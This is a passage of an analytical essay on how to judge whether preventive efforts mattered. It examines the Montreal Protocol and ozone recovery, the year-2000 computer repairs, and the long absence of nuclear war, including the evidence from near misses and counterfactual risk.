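The team first used models to work out the fingerprint, or pattern, that a fall in ozone-depleting substances should produce. They separated it from the pattern produced by greenhouse gases, which also affect ozone by cooling the upper atmosphere. They then compared the fingerprint with the observed trends and asked how often natural variability alone would produce a match that close.

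After 15 years of observations, the match was too close for variability to be a likely explanation, at 95% confidence. The match became clearer as data accumulated and was strongest in 2018, according to Cosmos. *Detection and attribution in stratospheric ozone recovery*, a summary by the lead author, Peidong Wang, attributes the trend mainly to declining emissions of ozone-depleting substances.

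The 95% means that natural variability would produce a match this close less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the treaty worked, or even that falling emissions caused the recovery. Solomon stated the result more loosely to MIT News, saying "with 95 percent confidence, it is recovering". The calculation depends on the models simulating natural variability correctly. Still, chemists had independent reasons to expect this pattern before anyone looked for it, so the case that emission cuts are healing the ozone layer is probably stronger than the 95% suggests.

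The official forecasts come from a scientific panel that reports to the treaty's members every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that in 2022 the panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue. According to the same article, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to levels before the hole. The panel has issued the executive summary of its next assessment, and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

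Recovery may take longer than projected in 2022. The Pulse of NH reports that researchers now expect the ozone hole to recover by the 2070s. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay global recovery by up to a decade.

### Would countries have cut emissions anyway?

All of this evidence is about the effect of cutting emissions. The effect of the treaty is the difference between what countries did and what they would have done without it. If every country would have given up CFCs just as quickly without it, the treaty would have achieved nothing, even though the cuts would have saved the ozone layer.

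Economists call the ozone layer a pure public good because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped protect it. Suppose five identical countries each gain $10 million for every thousand tons of CFCs that any of them cuts, and that cutting q thousand tons costs a country q²/2 million dollars. A country that considers only its own gain will cut 10,000 tons, because each further thousand would cost it more than $10 million. But each thousand tons is worth $50 million to the five countries together, so they would all do best if each cut 50,000 tons.

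The first outcome, where each country cuts 10, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no country can do better by changing only its own choice. Countries at a Nash equilibrium may still make substantial cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) argued in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* that this happened with CFCs in the late 1980s.

They used emissions data from the World Resources Institute. The theory predicts that voluntary cuts will rise with national income, almost linearly after adjusting for how much each country values the ozone layer. The data fitted this prediction. An earlier working paper, Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reports that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. On this view, the treaty mostly formalized cuts that its members were already willing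 to make.

The history gives some support to this. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate that, even if no other country had joined in, cutting CFCs would have gained the United States about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. The government therefore had a strong reason to cut CFCs without a treaty. The original treaty also required only a freeze in the first few years, a 20% cut from 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998, so countries that cut their use in the late 1980s did more than it required.

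Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected to the data. Many of the figures were imputed (estimated because no measurement was available). They showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme, and Wagner argued that the estimation method may have created the link between cuts and income.

For example, suppose a region cut its emissions by 30,000 tons, but nobody knows how much each of its three countries cut. A statistician might divide the total in proportion to national income. If the incomes are $100 billion, $200 billion and $300 billion, the countries are assigned cuts of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 tons. A graph of these cuts against income will show a straight line, whatever the countries actually did.

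In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied that the institute's data were appropriate because governments at the time were responding to them. They also disputed the charge that the estimates had produced a perfect correlation.

The first reply is only partly convincing. In the theory, each government's decision depends on what it believes the others are doing, and the figures available in the 1980s may well be a better guide to those beliefs than corrected ones. But the theory also has to explain how much each country really cut, and an estimate derived partly from national income is poor evidence of that.

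Even with perfect data, it would be hard to distinguish the two explanations with this test. The treaty set the same percentage cuts for all industrialized members. Richer countries generally used more CFCs, so equal percentages would also have produced larger cuts in richer countries.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) took a different approach and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the path of CFC emissions if countries cooperated with the path if each country managed its own, and found that the treaty had made a real difference. This comparison depends on a forecast of what countries would have done alone, so it has the same weakness as the growth rate in the world-avoided model. Both pairs of economists could be partly right if countries made the first cuts willingly but needed a treaty to agree on the rest.

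The timing of the early cuts doesn't settle the question either. Companies that expect a ban often start to change before it takes effect. In March 1988 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. The treaty had been signed six months earlier but was not yet in force, so the announcement could be an early effect of it. But a scientific panel had reported days earlier that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern latitudes, and DuPont may have been responding to that.

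### Why good compliance may mean little

High compliance is weak evidence that a treaty works, though admirers of the ozone treaty often point out that nearly every country has obeyed it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Governments choose which treaties to sign and what goes into them, so they may comply so well because they have promised little that they would not have done anyway. Downs and his colleagues were replying to scholars who had noticed that governments usually keep to the treaties they sign, even though violations are rarely punished, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think.

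They called the distance between what a treaty requires and what its members would do without it the depth of cooperation. The example of the five countries shows why depth matters. If a treaty requires each country to cut x thousand tons, a country that breaks the treaty and goes back to cutting 10 saves

(x − 10)² ÷ 2 million dollars,

assuming that the others carry on as before. A treaty that requires cuts of 10 gives nobody a reason to cheat. Every country will comply, and the treaty will have no effect. At 12 the temptation is $2 million, at 20 it is $50 million, and at 50, the best outcome for the group, it is $800 million. Deep treaties therefore need stronger enforcement than shallow ones, and a record of good compliance with shallow treaties doesn't show that countries would comply with a deep one.

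This is a form of selection on the outcome, but governments do the selecting. They never sign treaties that would require too much of them, or they remove the difficult clauses during negotiations, so those treaties don't appear in the compliance figures.

Comparing countries that signed a treaty with those that didn't may not isolate the treaty's effect, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. Researchers have debated this problem in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, that much of this difference came from which countries had chosen to accept it. She modeled that choice statistically and found little sign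 that the promise itself held governments back.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year by matching each country that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and they still found an effect. Matching removes only the differences that researchers have data on, such as income or past behavior, and not hidden ones such as a finance minister's private intentions. Von Stein had tried to allow for hidden differences in the model, but this required assumptions about them that nobody can fully check.

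In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, an environmental treaty similar to the ozone one, a group of European countries and Canada promised to cut sulfur emissions by 30%. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found in 2005 that members had cut their emissions substantially, but the researchers detected no effect from the treaty after accounting for the kind of country that joined.

The same method is hard to apply to ozone because every country eventually joined the treaty. This leaves no lasting group of outsiders to compare with the members, whereas researchers studying the year 2000 problem could compare countries that prepared with those that did not. Countries did join the ozone treaty at different times, and Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, used these decisions to test whether governments had influenced one another. They rejected the idea that free riding, or leaving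 the effort to others, explained the countries' choices. But this finding is about ratification, and a country can ratify a treaty without changing its emissions.

### What the treaty probably added

The best evidence that the ozone treaty changed what countries did comes from its later, stricter stages. In 1990 members replaced the planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China and India had refused to join the original treaty, but both joined within two years of the agreement on the fund, which suggests that the terms influenced at least these two countries.

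The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, the kind of enforcement that Downs and his colleagues thought a deep agreement would need. These restrictions could explain why free riding was rare. But hardly any country stayed outside long enough to suffer much from them, so, as with effective prevention, it is hard to tell whether the threat worked or was unnecessary.

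A violation of the ban gives better evidence of what it was preventing. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after scientists and journalists exposed the problem and the Chinese government acted. Some manufacturers evidently still preferred CFC-11 more than 20 years after the treaty, so not every company would have chosen to phase it out. It is less clear whether the treaty or Chinese law restrained them, since China had passed its law to comply with the treaty.

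The chemicals described in *Repair delayed* support the same conclusion. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as raw material for other products, and emissions from this use are rising while controlled uses have collapsed. The exempt uses are not a reliable control group, however, because they differed from the controlled uses from the start. Negotiators exempted them because they expected little of the gas to escape and because industry had few substitutes.

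Commercial interests are another possible cause of the cuts. Jonathan Wiener notes that the ozone treaty seems to contradict the economist Mancur Olson's theory that large groups will fail to provide goods that everyone shares. Wiener says that either the theory is wrong or supposedly public-spirited policies such as this one are really driven by special interests seeking profit. DuPont had been researching substitutes, and a worldwide ban would create a market for them. If this commercial interest was decisive, industry might give much less support to a treaty against a danger whose causes are still profitable when companies have no substitutes to sell.

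Several ozone scientists have nevertheless drawn lessons about diplomacy from it. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that people trying to reach agreement on global warming should study the treaty, though he admitted he had been "pretty naive about the politics" and had not expected it to work so well. Wang told Cosmos that the ozone research shows how countries can "swiftly follow these treaties to decrease emissions". His study measured ozone at different heights and in different months, so it would have found the same fingerprint whether countries had cut CFCs because of a treaty, a consumer boycott or a cheaper refrigerant.

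A lesson about diplomacy therefore has to be less certain than the chemistry. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that someone is 99% sure that emission cuts averted serious harm, and 70% sure that, if they did, the treaty caused most of the cuts. She should be about 69% sure that the treaty averted the harm by cutting emissions. If she also wants to recommend one feature of the treaty, such as the trade restrictions, and is 50% sure that this feature was essential to the treaty's success, her confidence in the whole argument should fall to about 35%. Of the three estimates she started with, more accurate ozone measurements could raise only the first, which is already close to 100%. The other two depend on evidence about what governments and companies would have done without the treaty, or with a different one.

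## Did the year-2000 computer repairs prevent anything?

The year-2000 repairs seem to offer the comparison group that the ozone treaty lacks. Some governments and companies worked on their computers for years while others hardly started, and both groups got through January 1, 2000 with little trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that most of the money had been wasted.

### The fault

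Two-digit years saved space in the 1960s, when storage was expensive, and many programmers kept using them long after it became cheap. A program that calculated ages by subtracting years would give the age of someone born in 1960 as 39 in 1999 (99 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Some faults appeared before 2000 because programs also processed future dates. A shop's card reader could treat a card issued in "97" and expiring in "00" as having expired before it was issued.

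Programmers could rewrite every year with four digits, which meant changing the programs and all their stored data together. Or they could use windowing, in which a program reads, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper but only postponed the problem.

The most frightening predictions were about embedded systems, the chips inside equipment such as elevators, pipelines and power stations. Billions were in use, and owners often didn't know which ones tracked the date.

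### Quiggin's case against the repairs

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, put the cost of the work at A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. He accepted that the repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems, but thought it would have been much cheaper to "fix on failure", repairing in advance only the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixing the rest if they broke.

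The cost figures are rough. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) attributes the $500 billion estimate to a Newsweek journalist and also cites a research firm's estimate of $320 billion. Quiggin himself suspected that the Australian figure was too high. Companies also spent some of the money on equipment they would have replaced within a few years anyway.

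Quiggin first cites countries that did little to prepare. Italy's official body for the problem didn't meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but computer failures caused no visible trouble there. Quiggin also cites small firms in the United States. Surveys had found that many of the 23 million weren't ready, but few reported problems in January.

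Quiggin also thought that the answer was already clear by the middle of 1999. Many organizations had started their 2000 financial year by then, and the consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

The Australian government's 17-page report on the program, written after 1 January 2000, did not try to compare costs with benefits. Quiggin found no serious evaluation anywhere else.

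Hindsight bias can't explain his view, because he published skeptical articles in the Australian press in September and December 1999. But he drew too strong a conclusion from the 1999 record. If the true average had been three critical failures a year, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and doubling that average gives about six for 2000. A count of zero therefore made a wave of critical failures unlikely, but a handful was still plausible. People had also been repairing systems for years by 1999. And the 1999 dates mainly tested programs that look ahead, such as accounting software, whereas a chip that reads only the current date would not fail until 2000 began.

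Quiggin argued that changing a battery resets a device's clock, so any device whose chip needed the right date to work would already have failed. Quiggin added that competent engineers would not have designed a device that way.

### What people found when they set the clocks forward

Engineers could test that claim by setting a computer's clock forward to see what would happen. A Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, expecting no problems, and the computers shut down the reactor. When Chrysler tried it at a car assembly plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

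Both examples come from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), a lecture in which Martyn Thomas defended the repairs. Thomas had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem. He also described a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and one on BP's oil platforms that the company thought justified its whole repair program. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have disabled ships' steering.

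These faults are strong evidence that the danger was real. They don't show how common serious faults were, since Thomas chose striking ones. But he gave a complete count for the food company Kraft, which tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and about three of those had a problem. Kraft counted all its controllers as critical, because it would have to stop a production line and destroy the food if it couldn't be sure the food was properly cooked.

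Early forecasts of failures among embedded chips as a whole were far too high. The Senate committee found that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail, while tests at the end of 1999 suggested 0.001%. The British government estimated that 7 billion chips were in use in 1996. For that many chips, the earlier rates would mean at least 140 million failures, and the later rate about 70,000.

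Quiggin had argued that leap years must have confused many programs before, and that the lack of publicity showed that these errors mattered little. Thomas's lecture gives a counterexample. On December 31, 1996, controllers at an aluminum plant failed because their software couldn't handle the 366th day of the year. The whole system shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control and avoid the damage.

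### Why Italy proves less than it seems to

A simple comparison between prepared and unprepared groups works only if one group's preparation doesn't affect the other. The year-2000 repairs did affect unprepared groups, because a company that sold software or equipment worldwide could fix a fault once and send the patch to every customer. The Conversation used this to explain why small firms and countries such as South Korea had so little trouble.

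Suppose two countries each have 1,000 serious faults, and patches from suppliers remove 900 in both. One country then removes 90 of the remaining 100 through its own work, while the other does nothing. The prepared country ends up with 10 faults and the unprepared one with 100. Comparing the two countries captures only the 90 faults removed by local work and misses the 900 that patches removed in each, so it understates how many failures the repairs prevented.

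Umpleby's *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (2001), which reports on a January 2000 conference for people who had managed repair programs, gives evidence that such spillovers reached Italy. When Italy's national coordinator checked with the main utilities in 1999, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies, which needed Italian electricity and telephones, had probably been working with the utilities without telling the government. Umpleby also noted that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems used in power networks, water supplies and pipelines, so a few companies could fix a large part of the world's infrastructure.

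Late starters could also reuse what others had learned. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programs with funding from the World Bank, repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and only a few cents by the end. But Young (2000), who managed two repair projects, recalled in *Reflection on Y2K* that the automated tools fell short of expectations and that contractors charged more the longer a firm waited. Waiting probably saved some firms more than others.

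Quiggin gave two answers to the idea that some countries had borrowed other people's fixes. The first was that officials had insisted that somebody must check vast numbers of individual devices, and nobody can borrow that work. This is a good objection to what officials had said, but once early starters had published which models were faulty, later ones could look for those models and ignore the rest.

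Quiggin's second answer was to ask why Australia hadn't borrowed fixes too. That may well have been the better plan for a small country, although it would have had to trust others to finish on time. If every country had waited, there would have been no fixes to borrow. Quiggin and Thomas could both be right, because Quiggin was asking what Australia gained from its own spending, while Thomas was defending the effort as a whole.

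### Were the quiet countries less exposed?

Defenders of the repairs also argued that less prepared countries depended less on computers. Quiggin called this absurd for a country like Italy, where computers were widespread. He added that the least advanced users should have suffered most, because they relied on old machines and programs.

Old programs make faults more likely, but the harm also depends on whether people can manage without the computer. Umpleby reported that the automatic systems in Russian and Ukrainian coal, oil and gas power stations had date problems, and that operators ran the plants by hand. American and European organizations had also helped to fix essential equipment in Russia.

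Italy had also spent more than its reputation for doing almost nothing suggests. Thomas quoted figures from the Cooperation Center that divide each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology it had. The United States spent about $195 per line and Italy about $97. These figures leave out earlier years, when the United States had already spent heavily. One estimate of total American spending, $134 billion, comes to nearly $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line overall.

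A third reply is that many failures went unreported. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described many. But the 32 included Britain, Canada and Australia, so underreporting wasn't limited to countries that had done little to prepare. Failures that nobody outside a company noticed also can't have been very disruptive. The US president's council on the problem said that small firms rarely mention faults they fix quickly, and Quiggin replied that this was exactly what "fix on failure" meant.

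### Three hypotheses

The dispute is easier to judge with three possibilities in view.

- **Grave danger:** without the repairs, essential services would have failed widely and for long enough to do serious harm.
- **Minor danger:** few systems had faults that mattered, so there was little to prevent.
- **Fixable danger:** many systems had real faults, but staff could have put most of them right soon after they appeared, at much lower cost.

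The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly each hypothesis predicted what people observed.

| Observation | Grave danger | Minor danger | Fixable danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little trouble where people prepared thoroughly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |
| Little trouble in Italy and similar countries | Weakly without spillovers, fairly strongly with them | Strongly | Fairly strongly |
| Few reports of trouble from small firms | Moderately | Strongly | Strongly |
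| No reported failure of a critical system in 1999 | Moderately | Strongly | Fairly strongly |
| Serious faults in tests before the date | Strongly | Weakly | Strongly |
| Far fewer faulty chips than experts expected | Weakly | Strongly | Moderately |
| Over 70% of companies surveyed had date faults before 2000, and the public noticed almost none | Moderately | Moderately | Strongly |

The first row is the observation people cite most often, and it is no help in choosing between the hypotheses.

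The evidence in the second row could be nearly decisive or almost worthless, depending on spillovers, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose someone starts out thinking the three hypotheses equally likely, and gives a quiet January in Italy a 95% chance if the danger was minor and an 80% chance if it was fixable. If she ignores spillovers, she might give it only a 10% chance if the danger was grave, and the quiet would then lower her probability of a grave danger from 33% to 5%. If she thinks patches and multinational companies would probably have protected Italy anyway, she might raise that 10% to 70%, and her probability of a grave danger would fall only to 29%.

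The tests are strong evidence that the danger was not minor, at least for the systems where people found serious faults. The low failure rate for chips is evidence against a grave danger, because predictions of long blackouts depended mostly on chips. A fixable danger fits the whole table best. The danger could also have been minor for some systems, grave for others and fixable for others, and Quiggin's advice to repair critical systems and wait on the rest assumes something like this.

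But fix on failure only works if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000, PathLAN, a program used by nine British hospitals, used the wrong ages for pregnant women when it calculated the risk of Down syndrome. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. According to Thomas, nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Quiggin would have made advance repairs only to systems that had to be available at every moment, such as an aircraft's navigation system. His rule would have left this fault in place, because a laboratory program can be switched off for a day.

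Waiting to fix systems until they failed would also have been harder if many failed at once. If a company has 20 repair teams and each fault takes a team eight hours, 100 faults take 40 hours of continuous work, and 2,000 take 800 hours, or more than a month. Whether waiting would have been sensible depends on how many faults there were, how serious they were, and how long each took to fix.

### Credit for any quiet outcome

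Quiggin thought incentives explained why so few people had questioned the spending. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would gain little if this saved money, and would take the blame if anything broke. Recommending full repair carried very little risk, because the manager could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. This is the reverse of the preparedness paradox, since prevention gets the credit when there may have been little to prevent.

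Lawsuits made the imbalance worse, particularly in the United States. Juries had little sympathy for companies that knew about a risk and ignored it, but nobody was likely to sue a company for repairing too much. Quiggin thought this helped explain why English-speaking countries, which have similar legal traditions, took the problem most seriously. Young described the same incentives from the inside when he called the work "all guts, no glory if we succeeded, and all blame had we failed".

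Umpleby mentioned a common argument that the danger must have been real because knowledgeable executives spent so much on it. If Quiggin is right about incentives, many of them would have spent the money even if the danger was not real. For the same reason, the Senate committee's judgment that the spending was necessary and the Cooperation Center's belief that it had averted a crisis are weak evidence of a real danger. Both bodies would probably have said these things whether or not they were true.

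Admissions that people made against their own interests deserve more weight. Thomas admitted that suppliers, consultants and others had exaggerated the threat to some extent. The Cooperation Center wrote that a "failure" in an embedded system had often meant losing some management information without interrupting service.

### The data that could have settled it

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, was one of the few people to publish a survey of real systems before 2000. In 1996, his concern about the danger influenced his decision to buy a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5% and the chance of no measurable damage to the economy at 20%.

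The university was a useful sample because it had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, including medical laboratories, hotel-like residences and ordinary offices. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reported on December 11 that most of their systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones just needed someone to reset the date in January. Others had to be replaced, including several radiation counters and two systems that controlled access to buildings, but the university could have managed without any of them. If an electronic lock failed, for example, somebody could fit an ordinary one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted, and that small firms doing nothing were probably acting rationally.

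However, manufacturers had patched all the major equipment with date faults, such as magnetic resonance scanners, and Anderson set those faults aside when he judged how bad things would have been. His survey is good evidence of what would have happened if Cambridge had done nothing while its suppliers did their work, but not of what would have happened if the suppliers had done nothing too.

It had also struck him that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic did nothing. He wrote that they "could not both be right" because they used similar equipment. But both could be right if the repairs had spillovers, so that the companies that did nothing were safe because others had paid.

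To separate the three hypotheses, researchers in 1999 would have needed a random sample of systems from each industry, copied before anyone patched them. They could then have set the copies' clocks forward and recorded how many failed, what harm each failure would have done, whether staff would have noticed it, and how long it took to fix. If few failed, the danger was minor. If many failed but staff could repair them within hours, it was fixable. If essential systems failed in ways that took weeks to repair, it was grave.

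Companies had run many of these tests but rarely published the results. Anderson complained that organizations had spent fortunes and refused to share their findings, and that suppliers answered his university's questions with letters apparently written by lawyers. The Cooperation Center attributed the lack of disclosure to worries about legal liability, security and trade secrets.

A large company could also have answered Quiggin's question about its own spending by leaving a random selection of its less important systems unrepaired. It could then have compared the cost of their failures with the cost of repairing the others. This would have shown whether local repairs were worth paying for once suppliers had sent out their patches. The company would still have needed to test unpatched copies to find out what the patches had prevented.

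## What does a long run without disaster prove?

Nuclear war has no date after which people can agree that the danger has passed, as they could by mid-January with the year-2000 problem. The world has gone just over 80 years without another nuclear attack, and many people take this as evidence that deterrence works or that the danger was never as great as it seemed.

### What 80 quiet years rule out

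Suppose the chance of nuclear war is p every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of 80 years without a war is then (1 − p)⁸⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 3.7%. At any higher yearly risk, a run this long would happen less than one time in 20. So 80 years without a nuclear war are compatible, at the 95% level, with any yearly risk up to about 3.7%.

| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a war | Chance of a war in the next 80 years |
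|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 2% | 20% | 80% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The run is strong evidence against the highest estimates. If the yearly risk had been 10%, the chance of 80 years without a war would have been about 1 in 4,600. But the run does little to distinguish between the lower estimates. Someone who initially considers 0.1% and 1% equally likely should move only to 67% in favor of 0.1%, even though a war within 80 years is unlikely at 0.1% and more likely than not at 1%. It would take about 300 years without a war to bring the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk down to 1%.

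The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. In October 1962 the United States found that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries were close to war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If the chance was one in three in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year, the chance of 80 years without disaster was 45%, the same as with a constant 1% annual risk. We therefore can't tell from the record whether most of the danger comes from rare crises or is spread evenly across the years, which would make an ordinary year twice as dangerous.

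The assumption of independence fails if people learn from a scare, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a direct line between their governments in 1963. It also fails if quiet years make people careless.

The 3.7% limit applies to the average risk in the past, and today's risk could be higher. Wheeler and Williams argue in *Surviving the Unmanageable* that the assumptions behind Cold War crisis management are no longer safe to rely on, because there are now more nuclear rivals and the technology is more volatile.

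### A missile heading for Tampa

People who want more evidence than the quiet years provide usually turn to near misses, events that could have led to disaster but did not. They disagree about what these events show. Hatfield, in *Luck in war*, contrasts two American defense secretaries. Robert McNamara, who held the office during the Cuban missile crisis, said that both sides had "lucked out". Donald Rumsfeld said that the West had won the Cold War through resolve and courage, not luck.

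The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American military's record of accidents and false alarms for *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One false alarm came on October 28, 1962, the day the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. Shortly before 9 a.m., radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported to the North American air defense command that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The command passed on the warning, but nothing exploded at 9:02.

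The operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. Two checks should have caught the mistake. Other radars covered the same area, but they weren't operating. The post also normally got advance notice of passing satellites, but the people who sent it had switched to other work because of the crisis.

Someone who trusts the safeguards can point out that nobody fired. A single missile aimed at Tampa made little sense as the start of a Soviet attack, and officers had to wait only a few minutes to find out whether it was real. Even if they had believed the report, war would still have required a decision by the president.

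Someone who credits luck can reply that both checks were missing at once, and that the crisis itself had removed at least one of them. The tape could also have simulated a much larger attack. Disaster is much more likely when one event can disable several safeguards. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. If a crisis knocks out all three one time in 1,000, that is about a thousand times more likely, and the danger is greatest when people are most likely to believe a false alarm.

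Sagan used incidents like this to compare two theories. High reliability theory holds that an organization can run a dangerous technology safely for a very long time if it puts safety first, has backups and learns from its mistakes. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan conceded that the absence of an accidental war seemed to favor the first theory, but he thought the details fitted Perrow's better. He argued that backups can cause accidents by making a system harder to understand, and that military organizations have reasons to hide their mistakes or explain them away. In November 1979, 17 years after the Moorestown alarm, test data again got into a live warning system, which falsely showed the air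 defense command a large Soviet attack.

Sagan presents good evidence against the claim that the safeguards worked as their designers intended, but weaker evidence about how close any of these incidents came to war. In 1979, for example, officers again checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Perrow's theory also doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so no number of years without one could refute it.

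Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, is more interested in what people have learned from such incidents. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, because leaders who think the last crisis was manageable may take more risks in the next one. He uses unpublished records to examine how French officials experienced and later interpreted the Cuban crisis. He also disputes the common view that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If he is right, the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev may not restrain others.

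He does not show how much of the long run without disaster was due to luck. When a leader steps back from a crisis out of fear, the outcome is not simply luck, even if nobody could have counted on that fear.

### How near misses make people bolder

Laboratory evidence supports Pelopidas's worry about overconfidence. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff read about a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which only chance prevented a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed clearly from those after a failure. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that this makes near misses harder to learn from than obvious failures.

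Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive in conditions that might damage its wheels. Everyone got data on the risk of failure, but the published screens show that only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose to drive more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and found that the near misses had made participants feel safer.

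It can be reasonable to feel safer after a near miss. The rover's operators already had data on the risk, so the story should have added little, but nobody has such data for nuclear war. Suppose an analyst thinks a false alarm in a crisis has either a 1% or a 20% chance of leading to war, with both figures equally likely. If one false alarm passes without war, she should raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 55%. It would be a mistake to feel much safer than that, or to forget that the alarm also showed that such alarms happen.

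Studies of storms mostly find that people become less cautious after a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after one. But the effect doesn't always appear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first missed the state, and the researchers found no sign that this made people less willing to evacuate for the second.

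People may respond differently to the same near miss depending on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance. They found that people take more risks if they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer if they think of it as one that almost did. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

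### Counting what almost happened

Near misses can still be useful to researchers who have very few disasters to study. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), which discusses how organizations learn from very rare events, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggest treating what happened as one draw from all the things that could have happened. An airline that has never had a collision can study near collisions, which are much more common. March and his colleagues also saw that near misses are hard to interpret, because each time a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that the danger is real and that pilots can deal with it.

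Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, has turned this idea into a calculation. Woo (2018), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, asks what small change could have turned a past event into a disaster, and how likely that change was. The yearly chance of disaster is then

how often near misses occur × the chance that one becomes a disaster.

Woo's best example is the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Before 1995 it had last erupted in 1630, so counting only eruptions gave a risk of roughly 0.3% a year. But the volcano had also gone through periods of unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which Woo interprets as failed eruptions. Counting them gives a yearly risk of about 1%, which implies that each had roughly a one in three chance of becoming an eruption. The standard catalogue of volcanoes, published shortly before the 1995 eruption, listed only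 the one in 1630. By 1997 the volcano had destroyed the island's capital.

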